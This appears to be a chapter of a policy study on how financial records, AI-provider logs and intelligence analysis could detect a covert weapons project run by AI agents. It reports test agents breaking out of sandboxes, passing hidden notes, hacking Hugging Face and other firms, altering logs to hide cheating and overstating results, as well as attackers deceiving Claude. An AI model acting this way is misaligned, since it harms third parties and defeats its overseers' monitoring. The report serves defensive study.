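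Some officers objected. In 1989 the head of Military Intelligence said he would not accept responsibility for money he couldn't follow once it had gone abroad, and the armed forces' finance chief took over the budget. In July 1992 a later finance chief, Vice-Admiral Murray, asked for the project's contracts. He received a list from Basson and then excuses, including that the only person with access to the contracts was abroad, but he never received copies.

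Officials also discussed whether to destroy the project's financial documents. The South African History Archive holds a 1991 letter about a request to destroy them (*TRC 13*) and a letter of 1 June 1992 refusing Basson permission to destroy documents about funding (*TRC 15*). Later in 1992 the Office for Serious Economic Offences, a state fraud investigator, was asking Knobel about the project's companies and transfers.

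Payments also gave the public some of its earliest clues. In the early 1990s the military handed the two main front companies to their managers on generous terms. It paid for research contracts that it was cancelling, so Delta G's managing director, Philip Mijburgh, a nephew of the defence minister, took over a business worth R20 million with R15 million in hand. Oppermann (1997) wrote in *How the taxpayer footed the bill for Project Coast* that Roodeplaat's ten shareholders became millionaires overnight. In Gould and Folb's list, however, only five of the ten payments exceeded R1 million, and two of those five went to the company and family trust of Roodeplaat's managing director.

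#### Four trunks and a trial

The breakthrough came after narcotics police arrested Basson in January 1997 on suspicion of dealing in Ecstasy. Soon afterwards, investigators found four trunks of project documents at an associate's home. The trunks held research reports, company papers and a list of poisons that Roodeplaat's head of research had given to police officers and others.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* shows how much the documents in the trunks helped investigators. South Africa had set up the commission to investigate human rights abuses under apartheid. In 1996, Knobel and an intelligence official told its staff that the program was purely defensive and no longer existed. Using the documents and scientists' testimony at public hearings in 1998, the commission found that the program had produced murder weapons, that individuals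 had enriched themselves, and that the military command had been "grossly negligent" in funding work it didn't understand. Fraud was outside the commission's mandate, so it left that to prosecutors, whose interim charge sheet alleged fraud of R50 million.

Basson's criminal trial ran from October 1999 to April 2002. A forensic auditor, Hennie Bruwer, had traced R340.9 million available to the project between 1987 and 1993, and prosecutors alleged that about R37 million of it had been diverted. They said Basson secretly owned the companies the diverted money had passed through, along with assets including an executive jet and a cottage near Windsor Castle. Basson replied that he had set up the companies as a front for Libyan, East German and Russian backers, and had used them to buy what the military needed.

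Judge Hartzenberg acquitted Wouter Basson of every charge. He found that the companies had served the armed forces, and that Bruwer had traced the wrong money because Project Coast had deliberately created false records.

The project's committee approved buying 500 kg of methaqualone from Croatia in 1992. Prosecutors argued that nobody had bought the drug and that the deal was a cover for fraud, but the judge accepted that the purchase was real. Bank records could show that money had moved, but only the goods or a reliable witness could have settled what it had bought.

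The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* recommended that covert military spending be audited in the same way as any other spending. Those audits would help only if the auditors also physically checked what was in storage.

### How banks look for weapons money

Officials call the funding of weapons of mass destruction "proliferation financing." The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for detecting it. Since October 2020 the standards have required countries, banks and cryptocurrency companies to assess how exposed they are to proliferation financing, and FATF published guidance for these assessments in 2021. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) describes how the controls work in practice.

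When a bank opens an account, it has to establish who the customer is, who owns the company and what kind of business to expect. It compares names with sanctions lists at that point and again as payments go through. It also uses software to flag payments that don't fit the customer's business, and staff review them. If the staff are still suspicious, they send a suspicious activity report to the country's financial intelligence unit, which analyses such reports and passes useful ones to investigators.

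A bank that finances a shipment or guarantees payment also receives trade documents, such as the invoice and the bill of lading, which describes the cargo. But in much of world trade, the seller ships the goods and the buyer pays later, an arrangement called open account. The bank then handles a transfer with little or no information about the goods. FATF lists this as a weakness, along with the sparse explanations that accompany most wire transfers.

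The rules on proliferation financing are also narrower than their name suggests. FATF defines the risk as someone breaching or evading certain United Nations sanctions. In June 2025 those sanctions covered only North Korea, and the sanctions on Iran returned that September. Many countries consider wider risks, but banks are best equipped to find people and places already on a list. In 2022 American authorities asked banks to use a specific term in reports about possible evasion of export controls on Russia and Belarus, and in 2023 they added another for evasion anywhere in the world. Banks have used the Russian term more, mainly because those restrictions are broader and the payments are easier to recognise. A new company in an ordinary town that buys laboratory equipment from domestic suppliers would fit neither term.

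### What banks have found

FATF offers little evidence that banks often detect money meant for weapons programs. By April 2025, only 26 of the 194 countries it had assessed complied fully with its rule on freezing the assets of people and companies sanctioned over weapons proliferation. FATF (2025) rated 16% as effective in practice. Many countries do not treat proliferation financing as a crime, and nearly a third did not list suspicious activity reports among their ways of detecting it. Successful investigations and prosecutions "remain scarce", and the obstacles are much the same as those FATF listed in 2010.

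Bank reports were important in several of the cases that FATF describes, but someone else had often pointed to the suspect first.

- In France, banks reported two companies that were buying electronic components for a Russian customer. The financial intelligence unit had already published a warning about the companies and their owner.
- In Canada, police told the financial intelligence unit in 2017 that they suspected an electronics company. Bank reports then gave the police new suspects and led to another investigation.
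- In India, customs officers seized a ship in 2020 and found equipment with missile uses that its papers had misdescribed.
- In the United States, a drug enforcement agent posing as a trafficker received an offer of nuclear material from Myanmar. The seller pleaded guilty in January 2025.

The Canadian case best shows the value of financial records, which added names that the police didn't have. But most of FATF's evidence concerns states. FATF found few examples of groups or individuals using the financial system to pay for such weapons. That may be because few have tried, because banks miss those who do, or both.

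#### One million dollars

The hypothetical laboratory would spend $1 million a year and be much harder to spot than a state program. Project Coast spent about 16 times as much a year, at the 1992 exchange rate. World trade in goods is worth roughly $25 trillion a year, or 25 million times the laboratory's spending. The $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025 would fund 1,500 such laboratories for a year.

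A bank compares the laboratory with other small companies, not with the whole of world trade. Spending of $1 million a year is about $83,000 a month, which might cover wages and rent at a firm of ten people.

### How an AI agent pays

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't open a bank account in its own name. It has to use someone else's account, card or wallet, or pose as a person. Cass, the agent with the mug shop, used a payment card supplied by its makers.

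#### Cards

The card networks have built systems for AI agents that pay openly. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, give an approved agent a token that replaces the card number and works only for that agent, within limits the cardholder has set. The bank that issued the card has already checked the cardholder's identity. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced that September, adds a digitally signed record of what the user authorised the agent to buy.

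Such a record is a bit like an end-user certificate in that it ties a purchase to a person who approved it, but unlike Iraq's certificates, it is hard to forge. However, it shows only what the user agreed to buy, and the stated purpose can be false even when the approval is genuine.

#### Stablecoins

Agents can also pay in stablecoins, as they do on RentAHuman. In May 2025, Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, released x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service without opening an account there. The agent requests something, the service returns a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment, and the service delivers. The protocol suits small purchases such as data or computing time. A laboratory equipment dealer is more likely to send an invoice and wait for a bank transfer.

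The identity checks depend on who holds the wallet. Under FATF's standards, a company that keeps or transfers cryptocurrency for customers must identify them and send their details with any transfer to another such company. But people can also run wallets on their own computers, where no company checks who they are. They usually do face checks when they buy stablecoins with ordinary money or convert them back into it. An American law of July 2025 applies anti-money-laundering rules to stablecoin issuers and requires them to be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered. Its main provisions take effect by January 2027.

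Most stablecoins move on public ledgers, so an investigator who links a single wallet to the project can trace where its money went. FATF reports that investigators have used such tracing to find connections even when the sums were small. But the ledgers don't name the wallets' owners, and some services mix many people's payments to hide where the money went.

#### The person behind the account

The law nearly always links money to a named person. When a company opens an account in the United States, the bank has to identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person who controls it. Nearly every American state has also adopted a law under which a contract made by software can bind the person who uses that software.

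In the hidden-human variant, the name might be false or belong to someone who lent an account without asking questions. Van Remoortere was a real businessman with a real account, so an identity check would not have raised suspicion.

In the no-human variant, the unwitting account holder could expose the project, since nearly everyone would notice $83,000 leaving their account every month. The project would need an account holder for whom such sums are routine, such as a company that already lets agents do its purchasing. Even there, a bookkeeper could uncover the project by asking what a payment had bought and where the goods were now. She would have to do more than Project Coast's auditors, who checked only signatures and totals.

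An agent might instead try to earn or steal the money. But Cass failed to sell a mug, and a theft victim would have good reason to call the police.

### What a bank, a payment company and a platform would see

Suppose the laboratory hires its 20 contractors through a freelance platform and pays its 60 suppliers by bank transfer and card. At an average of $12,500 per recipient, the contractors receive $250,000 in total and the suppliers $750,000.

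| Company | What it would see | What it would probably miss | What might prompt a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The account holder, the money coming in, the suppliers paid by transfer and the total sent to the platform | What the suppliers delivered and where | A new company with large costs, no sales and an unclear source of money |
| Payment company | The card or wallet, the amounts, the sellers and perhaps that an agent was paying | Bank transfers and, usually, the individual goods | Logins from places that don't match the customer's stated location |
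| Freelance platform | The job descriptions, messages and workers' names, and often the address of the site | The suppliers and the source of the money | Vague jobs at one address for a client whom nobody has met |

The bank has only weak grounds for suspicion, because lawful start-ups also spend for months before they sell anything. It could ask where the money came from, and an honest founder could point to an investor or a loan. But the person behind a hidden-human project might also be able to answer truthfully, if the money was their own.

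The freelance platform would probably hold the most revealing records, since only it can see what the client asked people to do. But such platforms have had particular reason to worry about workers, because North Korea raises money for its weapons through IT workers, many of whom find remote jobs under false or borrowed identities. In the case of the hypothetical laboratory, a false client hires real workers. Checking clients as carefully as workers would close much of that gap.

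Once someone has a reason to look, financial records should be about as useful for investigating an AI-directed project as they were for investigating state programs. FATF's standards require banks to keep transaction records for at least five years, and the AI can't delete the bank's copy. An investigator with the right account number could quickly get a list of suppliers to question and deliveries to trace. A network of companies like Basson's could slow the investigation a great deal, but each extra company needs a registered name and usually another account.

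### The cost of looking harder

Banks already send far more reports than anyone can investigate closely. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a guilty customer, and risks much less by reporting an innocent one. Adding "buys laboratory equipment" to the list of warning signs would produce many more reports about universities, clinics and small biotechnology firms. Companies also told FATF that authorities rarely say whether their reports were useful, so companies have difficulty improving them.

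The reports also intrude on people's privacy. In most countries a bank may not tell customers that it has reported them, so they have no chance to correct a mistake. Payment records show medical treatment, religious giving and political support as readily as purchases of equipment. A freelance platform that searched its clients' messages for signs of weapons work would read a great deal of private correspondence and find very little evidence of such work.

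Lawful customers can also lose access to banking. Sanctions software matches names despite differences in spelling, and countries told FATF that it often picks out the wrong person. Someone with a common name may have to prove repeatedly that he isn't on the list. When checks become expensive, a bank may instead close the accounts of a whole group, such as small charities or companies that trade with certain countries. Lawful businesses run by AI agents could easily become another such group. If banks and card networks shut them out, some would turn to wallets that nobody checks, and investigators would lose the records they now have.

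A narrower approach would ask banks for faster answers instead of more reports. If a supplier, a contractor or a customs officer had already raised a specific concern about a bank customer, an investigator could get a court order for that customer's payments and check them within days. This would expose far fewer people's finances. It would not find projects that no one suspected, but banks have not been good at finding those anyway.

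## Records held by AI providers and networks

A bank can see that a customer paid a laboratory supplier, but usually not why the customer wanted the goods. The company that runs the customer's AI agent may be able to see both. Most agents rely on a hosted model, which runs on an AI provider's computers. Whatever the agent reads or writes passes through those computers, and the provider can keep a copy and examine it.

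An AI provider's records can hold a covert project's plans, letters and orders together, all timestamped. No outside company held such a collection for a weapons program, though Oxoid had invoices for the growth media Iraq bought. In the cases disclosed so far, AI providers learned a great deal from their records once they had a reason to read them, but finding that reason sometimes took weeks or months.

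### What a provider can see

An agent's software repeatedly sends the model the instructions and whatever the agent has found so far. The model returns text or a request to use a tool, such as a web browser, and the software carries out the request and sends back the result. The provider can therefore see the task, the documents the agent reads, every requested action and much of what happens next. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the provider can read that too.

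Account details let investigators connect one customer to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine accounts that the company linked to a team of Russian freelancers writing software for attack drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who looked only at those eight would have found nothing wrong.

No company could pay people to read all of this traffic, so programs called classifiers check it for signs of prohibited use and can block requests. Human investigators follow up on suspicious accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse found by automated screening and its investigators, but it cannot count the accounts they missed.

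Anthropic says that after a finding, it bans every account it can link to the people responsible, adjusts its classifiers, and passes information to authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. A ban cuts a customer off from one company's models, but closing a laboratory would still require someone with legal powers to go there.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example,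 the agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the work.

This was a hidden-human project, and the humans hid their purpose from Claude as well. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The deception worked for a time, but "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

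The agents had at times made several requests a second, which Anthropic takes as proof that no person was typing them. The hypothetical laboratory's agent would not stand out in this way, because dealing with 80 contractors and suppliers over a year might take only a few dozen messages a day, as it might for any small company's agent.

Anthropic's report gives no starting date for the campaign, so readers can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, add that Anthropic published no evidence for attributing the campaign to China and did not explain how it measured the agents' share of the work.

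### Intrusions during testing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, though nobody had asked them to. The AI Security Institute's incident came to light in the same weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have published details, already had records of what the agents did, so their cases are a good test of whether companies notice what is in their own files.

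#### OpenAI

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. It had cut the agents off from the internet and switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to earlier training runs. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Others found it and added their own, and by 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet.

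A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents using the store to exchange messages. They advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked the store offline. The security team found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, repaired it and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. OpenAI's technical report says the significance of the messages was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the problem.

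Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they expected to find answers to the test there. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual use of internal logins led OpenAI to look at its agents, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. This was 23 days after the alarm of 27 June and 69 days after the first note.

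The agents had described their actions openly. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then cited its goal of solving the task. OpenAI later ran the review software from its public products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

A provider's log is also safe only if the agent can't reach it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the grading software. A customer's agent would find it much harder to reach the provider's logs because it runs outside the provider's network.

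#### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test systems.

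In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same real company. Each time, it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real and carried on. Anyone reading that reasoning would have seen the problem, but nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

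In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public code library. The library's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) classes this incident and Anthropic's as configuration errors, unlike OpenAI's, which it classes as a breakout. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with questions about its ability to detect such behaviour as it happens.

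| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Not stated | Sustained activity |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days for Hugging Face and 9 for OpenAI, from 11 July | At OpenAI, odd use of internal logins, then matching stolen credentials |
| Anthropic's agents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | A search of stored test records |
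| Meta's agent | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic took a day to find what it had missed for three months, so its records had been good enough. West German officials were in a similar position with the Rabta contracts. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI companies, because they had turned off the safeguards they normally use to monitor customers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. But a company that doesn't check its own tests closely may also overlook a customer who gives it no cause for alarm.

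### Requests and purposes

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes six cases in which customers in China, Russia and Yemen used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, or for the buying and intelligence-gathering behind them. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover this kind of work, often from recovered hardware. The company also said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

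The Yemeni case shows that a provider can see evidence of a weapons test soon after it happens. A group in the north of the country used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members returned to ask Claude why.

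Purchasing is much harder to judge than rocket guidance, which is a fairly recognisable subject. The case most like the hypothetical laboratory involved a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and to draft requests for quotations that disguised the customer. Browser agents collected prices for about 40 items per tender. The stated use for one order was civilian biomedical work. Anthropic calls such activity "particularly challenging" to identify because each request seems "individually mundane".

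The manager had Claude write briefings for a superior, and these gave the clearest evidence of purpose because they described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A provider that saw only the quotation requests would have known what the customer was buying but would have had to guess why. Logs can also be wrong about what an operation achieved. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

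Provider records may therefore work best in the no-human variant, where defectors are no use. A person who conceals a purpose can keep it from the model, as the Yemeni group tried to. If the agent itself adopted the covert project, the purpose must arise somewhere in its own work, where the provider could read it. OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the grading software. This advantage lasts only while agents write their reasoning in plain language and someone reads it.

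### Detection in depth

Mittelsteadt and colleagues start from the premise that no single company or tool will see enough. Their proposal, "detection-in-depth", concerns agents that carry out cyberattacks, but some of it applies to other covert projects. They cite modelling in which small improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who fails must try again and may be noticed each time. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of detection:

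1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Doubling the chance to 10% raises the total to 88%.

The first function in the proposal is discovery, or generating signals where defenders now have none. Defenders can set up honeypots, decoy computers that no lawful user has any reason to touch, so nearly every alarm is worth investigating. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, built one that hides instructions in its text that only an AI would follow and measures how fast the visitor replies. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen looked like AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of them. Agents that hacked on their own were evidently still rare among the attackers it attracted, although it received only a small part of the world's attacks.

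Honeypots might also help detect an agent operating outside anyone's control. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys among the resources it would need to keep going for months, such as computing power, logins for cloud services and money. They call the idea speculative, and nobody yet knows how to tell such an agent from one that still has a human operator. The signs of such an agent might be fairly ordinary. Before Mythos 5 could upload its malicious package, it needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found an email service that didn't require one. Repeated failed sign-ups and attempts to raise money could be a useful warning if one organisation saw enough of them.

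The hypothetical laboratory doesn't break into computers, so it would probably never access a honeypot. The nearest equivalent would be a decoy seller of something with almost no lawful buyers.

The second function, analysis, means deciding which signals matter. One study cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues found that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never review 67% of them. AI can help sort alerts, and in one controlled test analysts who used it finished their investigations 45 to 61% faster. But an attacker may manipulate the AI, or the AI may dismiss a real intrusion as harmless. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff reviewed the alarm and traced it to the right agents but misjudged how much it mattered, so greater speed would not have solved the problem.

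The third function, coordination, combines what different organisations have noticed. The proposal includes a common format for public alerts and an international exchange for AI and cloud companies.

### Identifiers for agents

A company that receives a message from an AI agent usually can't tell which agent sent it, or even that an agent did. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that each agent present a digital credential with an identifying number that stays the same across encounters and is cryptographically hard to forge. The credential would also list the agent's operator, its model and what it is allowed to do. A registry would issue and update the credentials, and cancel them when necessary.

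They illustrate this with an imaginary hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The insurer checks the agent's credential against the registry and sees that the agent may submit claims on behalf of a named employee. When the agent also asks for a patient's old records, the insurer can see that it has exceeded its permissions, block it and contact the hospital, which discovers that someone has hijacked the agent.

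Existing schemes can verify less than the example suggests. They can establish who issued a credential or who operates the agent, and whether the credential is still valid. They are weaker at confirming what the agent is allowed to do or who is accountable for it, and they cannot yet confirm what software it is running from moment to moment. An agent still has a valid credential if it has been hijacked or if its operator has lied about its purpose.

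Whoever receives the agent's messages has to check its credentials. Every supplier, bank or website would need software that reads them, and dozens of incompatible formats are already in development. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would begin with health care and finance, where regulators could make identifiers compulsory or governments could help pay for them. Identifiers would presumably reach dealers in second-hand laboratory equipment much later.

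Identifiers also reveal which companies work together and what their agents do. Keeping detailed records for investigators may conflict with privacy laws that require companies to hold as little personal data as possible, and a central registry would attract hackers.

The main weakness of identifiers is that people can choose not to use them. Someone who runs an agent on their own hardware can leave the credential out, and others may steal credentials or keep changing them. An agent that uses an ordinary web browser can look like a person, and in one study 6 of 30 agents already imitated human web traffic. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept these limits but argue that if enough lawful agents identify themselves, security teams can examine the rest more closely. That should help a bank whose systems receive a lot of automated traffic. It would do little for a supplier that receives an email,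 because the email may give no sign that an agent wrote it.

### Work that no provider sees whole

A customer can also divide a project among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trying to produce malicious code succeeded 43% of the time when they split the work between two AI models, against 3% when they used either model alone. Real attackers have also combined models, using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a campaign against the Mexican government.

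The work for the hypothetical laboratory would be very easy to divide among AI providers. One company's model might write job advertisements for electricians while another's compared refrigerator prices, and neither provider would have a reason to ask questions. The provider of the planning agent would have the most useful records.

There may be no AI provider with records if the project runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading hosted ones, though the gap can be smaller on particular tasks. In April 2026 an open-weight model called GLM-5.1 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws. In August, OpenAI predicted that open models would soon match the abilities of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

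Provider monitoring gives only a temporary advantage against each new ability, because models on private machines match hosted ones within months. If a hosted agent can plan and staff a laboratory one year, someone will probably be able to do the same with a private model the next. A year-long project could even start on a hosted model and finish on a private one.

Some people with something to hide have not made that move. Attackers who use open models have often still used hosted ones for the hardest steps. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese researcher who ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. Anthropic found the part of the work that went through Claude. The Yemeni group was better prepared for a ban, because by the time Anthropic closed its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked offline and without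 Claude.

An agent on a private machine would still leave records with the people and companies it dealt with. The laboratory's 60 suppliers and 20 contractors would have the agent's emails. The companies that provided its mailboxes, phone numbers and websites would have records of who signed up and when, but neither group would have the agent's plans.

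## Weighing and combining incomplete evidence

Investigators who find traces of a possible covert project still have to judge what the traces mean, and they can get this wrong. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told their government that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making more, but it had neither.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim about mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum, as Prados recounts in *The Record on Curveball* (2007). He told German intelligence that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq had put germ production on vehicles to hide it from inspectors. The Germans passed his story to the DIA, where he became known as Curveball, but refused to let the Americans question him.

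According to the *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the presidential WMD Commission's 2005 report, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from the source codenamed Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. The agencies became more confident in their conclusions as the reports accumulated.

| Date | What American analysts concluded about Iraq |
|---|---|
| 1999 | It is "probably continuing work" on biological agents |
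| December 2000 | One credible source suggests that it has produced agents, but they cannot confirm this |
| October 2001 | It continues to produce at least three agents |
| October 2002 | It "has" biological weapons ("high confidence") |

Three other informants had mentioned mobile or transportable plants, in one report each. One recanted in October 2003. Another came through an Iraqi exile group, and the DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But it never withdrew his report, so analysts began using it again two months later and relied on it in the October 2002 estimate. They attributed the claim about the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources", which made the evidence sound broad when most of it came from one man.

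There had been warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he didn't speak it. By early 2001 the Germans were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his account was true. The DIA did not try to vet him. Its officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts, who could judge only whether his story was technically plausible.

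#### Evidence that could only point one way

Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts discounted this evidence and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. A CIA memorandum likewise explained UNSCOM's years of fruitless searches for mobile plants as a sign that the plants were "well hidden".

A failed search should lower confidence at least a little. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the laboratories exist, and a search would find them half the time if they did. After one failed search, the analyst's confidence should be

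(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

After three independent searches fail, the probability should be 33%. It would stay at 80% only if the searches had no chance of success. The analysts had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had fooled them before 1991. The WMD Commission accepts that it was reasonable to start by assuming that Iraq still had weapons, but it criticizes the analysts because this assumption became so fixed that they were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had none.

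Curveball's story also made other evidence look stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that one analyst told the commission the story had "pushed" the chemical weapons experts to be bolder. An internal CIA summary from December 2002 gave as one reason to believe him that American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built a replica and that only drawings existed.

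#### The doubts that did not reach Powell

Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said a German officer warned him privately in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Drumheller passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he could not imagine that the case depended on one man. In December his deputy argued with a CIA weapons analyst over whether to trust Curveball, and the analyst won.

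Colin Powell used the story at the United Nations on 5 February 2003 without hearing of these doubts. Drumheller says he warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, by phone the night before. Tenet remembers a call but no warning, and writes that the German officer later denied calling Curveball a fabricator. Prados finds the denials by Tenet and his deputy hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

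After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA believed were mobile plants for making biological agents. Curveball said he recognised parts of them from photographs. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen and that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. The commission, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments of Iraq's weapons.

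American officials had made the opposite mistake with Alibek when they at first dismissed his true account of Soviet research. In both cases they gave too much weight to whether the story matched what they already believed.

### Al-Shifa and yellow rain

Physical evidence can mislead as badly as an informant. On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. US officials said that the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was soil that a CIA operative had collected near the factory. A laboratory had found a chemical used to make VX in the soil.

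The factory was one of Sudan's main producers of medicines, though officials at first said it made no commercial products. Its owner hired an American chemist, whose team took samples from the ruins and found no trace of the suspect chemical. That doesn't prove the first test wrong, because the later samples came from different spots at a site that had since been bombed. But the United States never let outsiders test its sample, and in 1999 it unfroze the owner's bank accounts rather than defend the freeze in court. Officials who had recommended the strike kept defending it.

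Even an accurate test would have shown only that the chemical was in that patch of soil, not who had put it there. A single sample also can't show how often the same test would come out positive beside an ordinary factory.

A similar gap was central to the "yellow rain" affair. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found the toxins in a few samples. The US government later put the deaths at more than 10,000.

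Matthew Meselson, who later mapped the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and several colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. They proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which can defecate in swarms while flying. In 1984 they watched a shower of these droppings fall in Thailand. Britain's defence laboratory found none of the toxins in the samples it tested, and American officials who re-interviewed refugees found many of the accounts unreliable.

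Most scientists who have examined the spots accept the bee explanation, but some people still defend the wider charge. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified evidence in 2007 and found strong support for the view that someone had used chemical or biological weapons, though they did not reach a definitive judgment. The American government has never withdrawn its accusation. Bee droppings can explain the yellow spots on leaves, but not necessarily every illness or death that refugees reported.

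In 1981 nobody had checked how often yellow spots appear in Southeast Asian forests where no aircraft had passed. A sign that looks sinister may be common, but investigators can't learn this if they examine only suspicious places.

### One covert project among a million

The base rate is how common the target is among the cases examined. When it is very low, most of the alarms from even a good test are false.

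Suppose AI agents are running a million purchasing projects, one of which is covert. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of covert projects and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. These assumed rates are generous, and nobody has measured them for any real method.

Covert projects flagged: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

Lawful projects flagged: 999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Share of flags that are right: 0.9 ÷ 10,000.9 ≈ 1 in 11,000

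At one working day per flag, checking them all would keep about 45 investigators busy for a year. They would get about 10,000 flags even if there were no covert project, so they can't tell from the number of flags whether one exists.

#### Requiring several tests to agree

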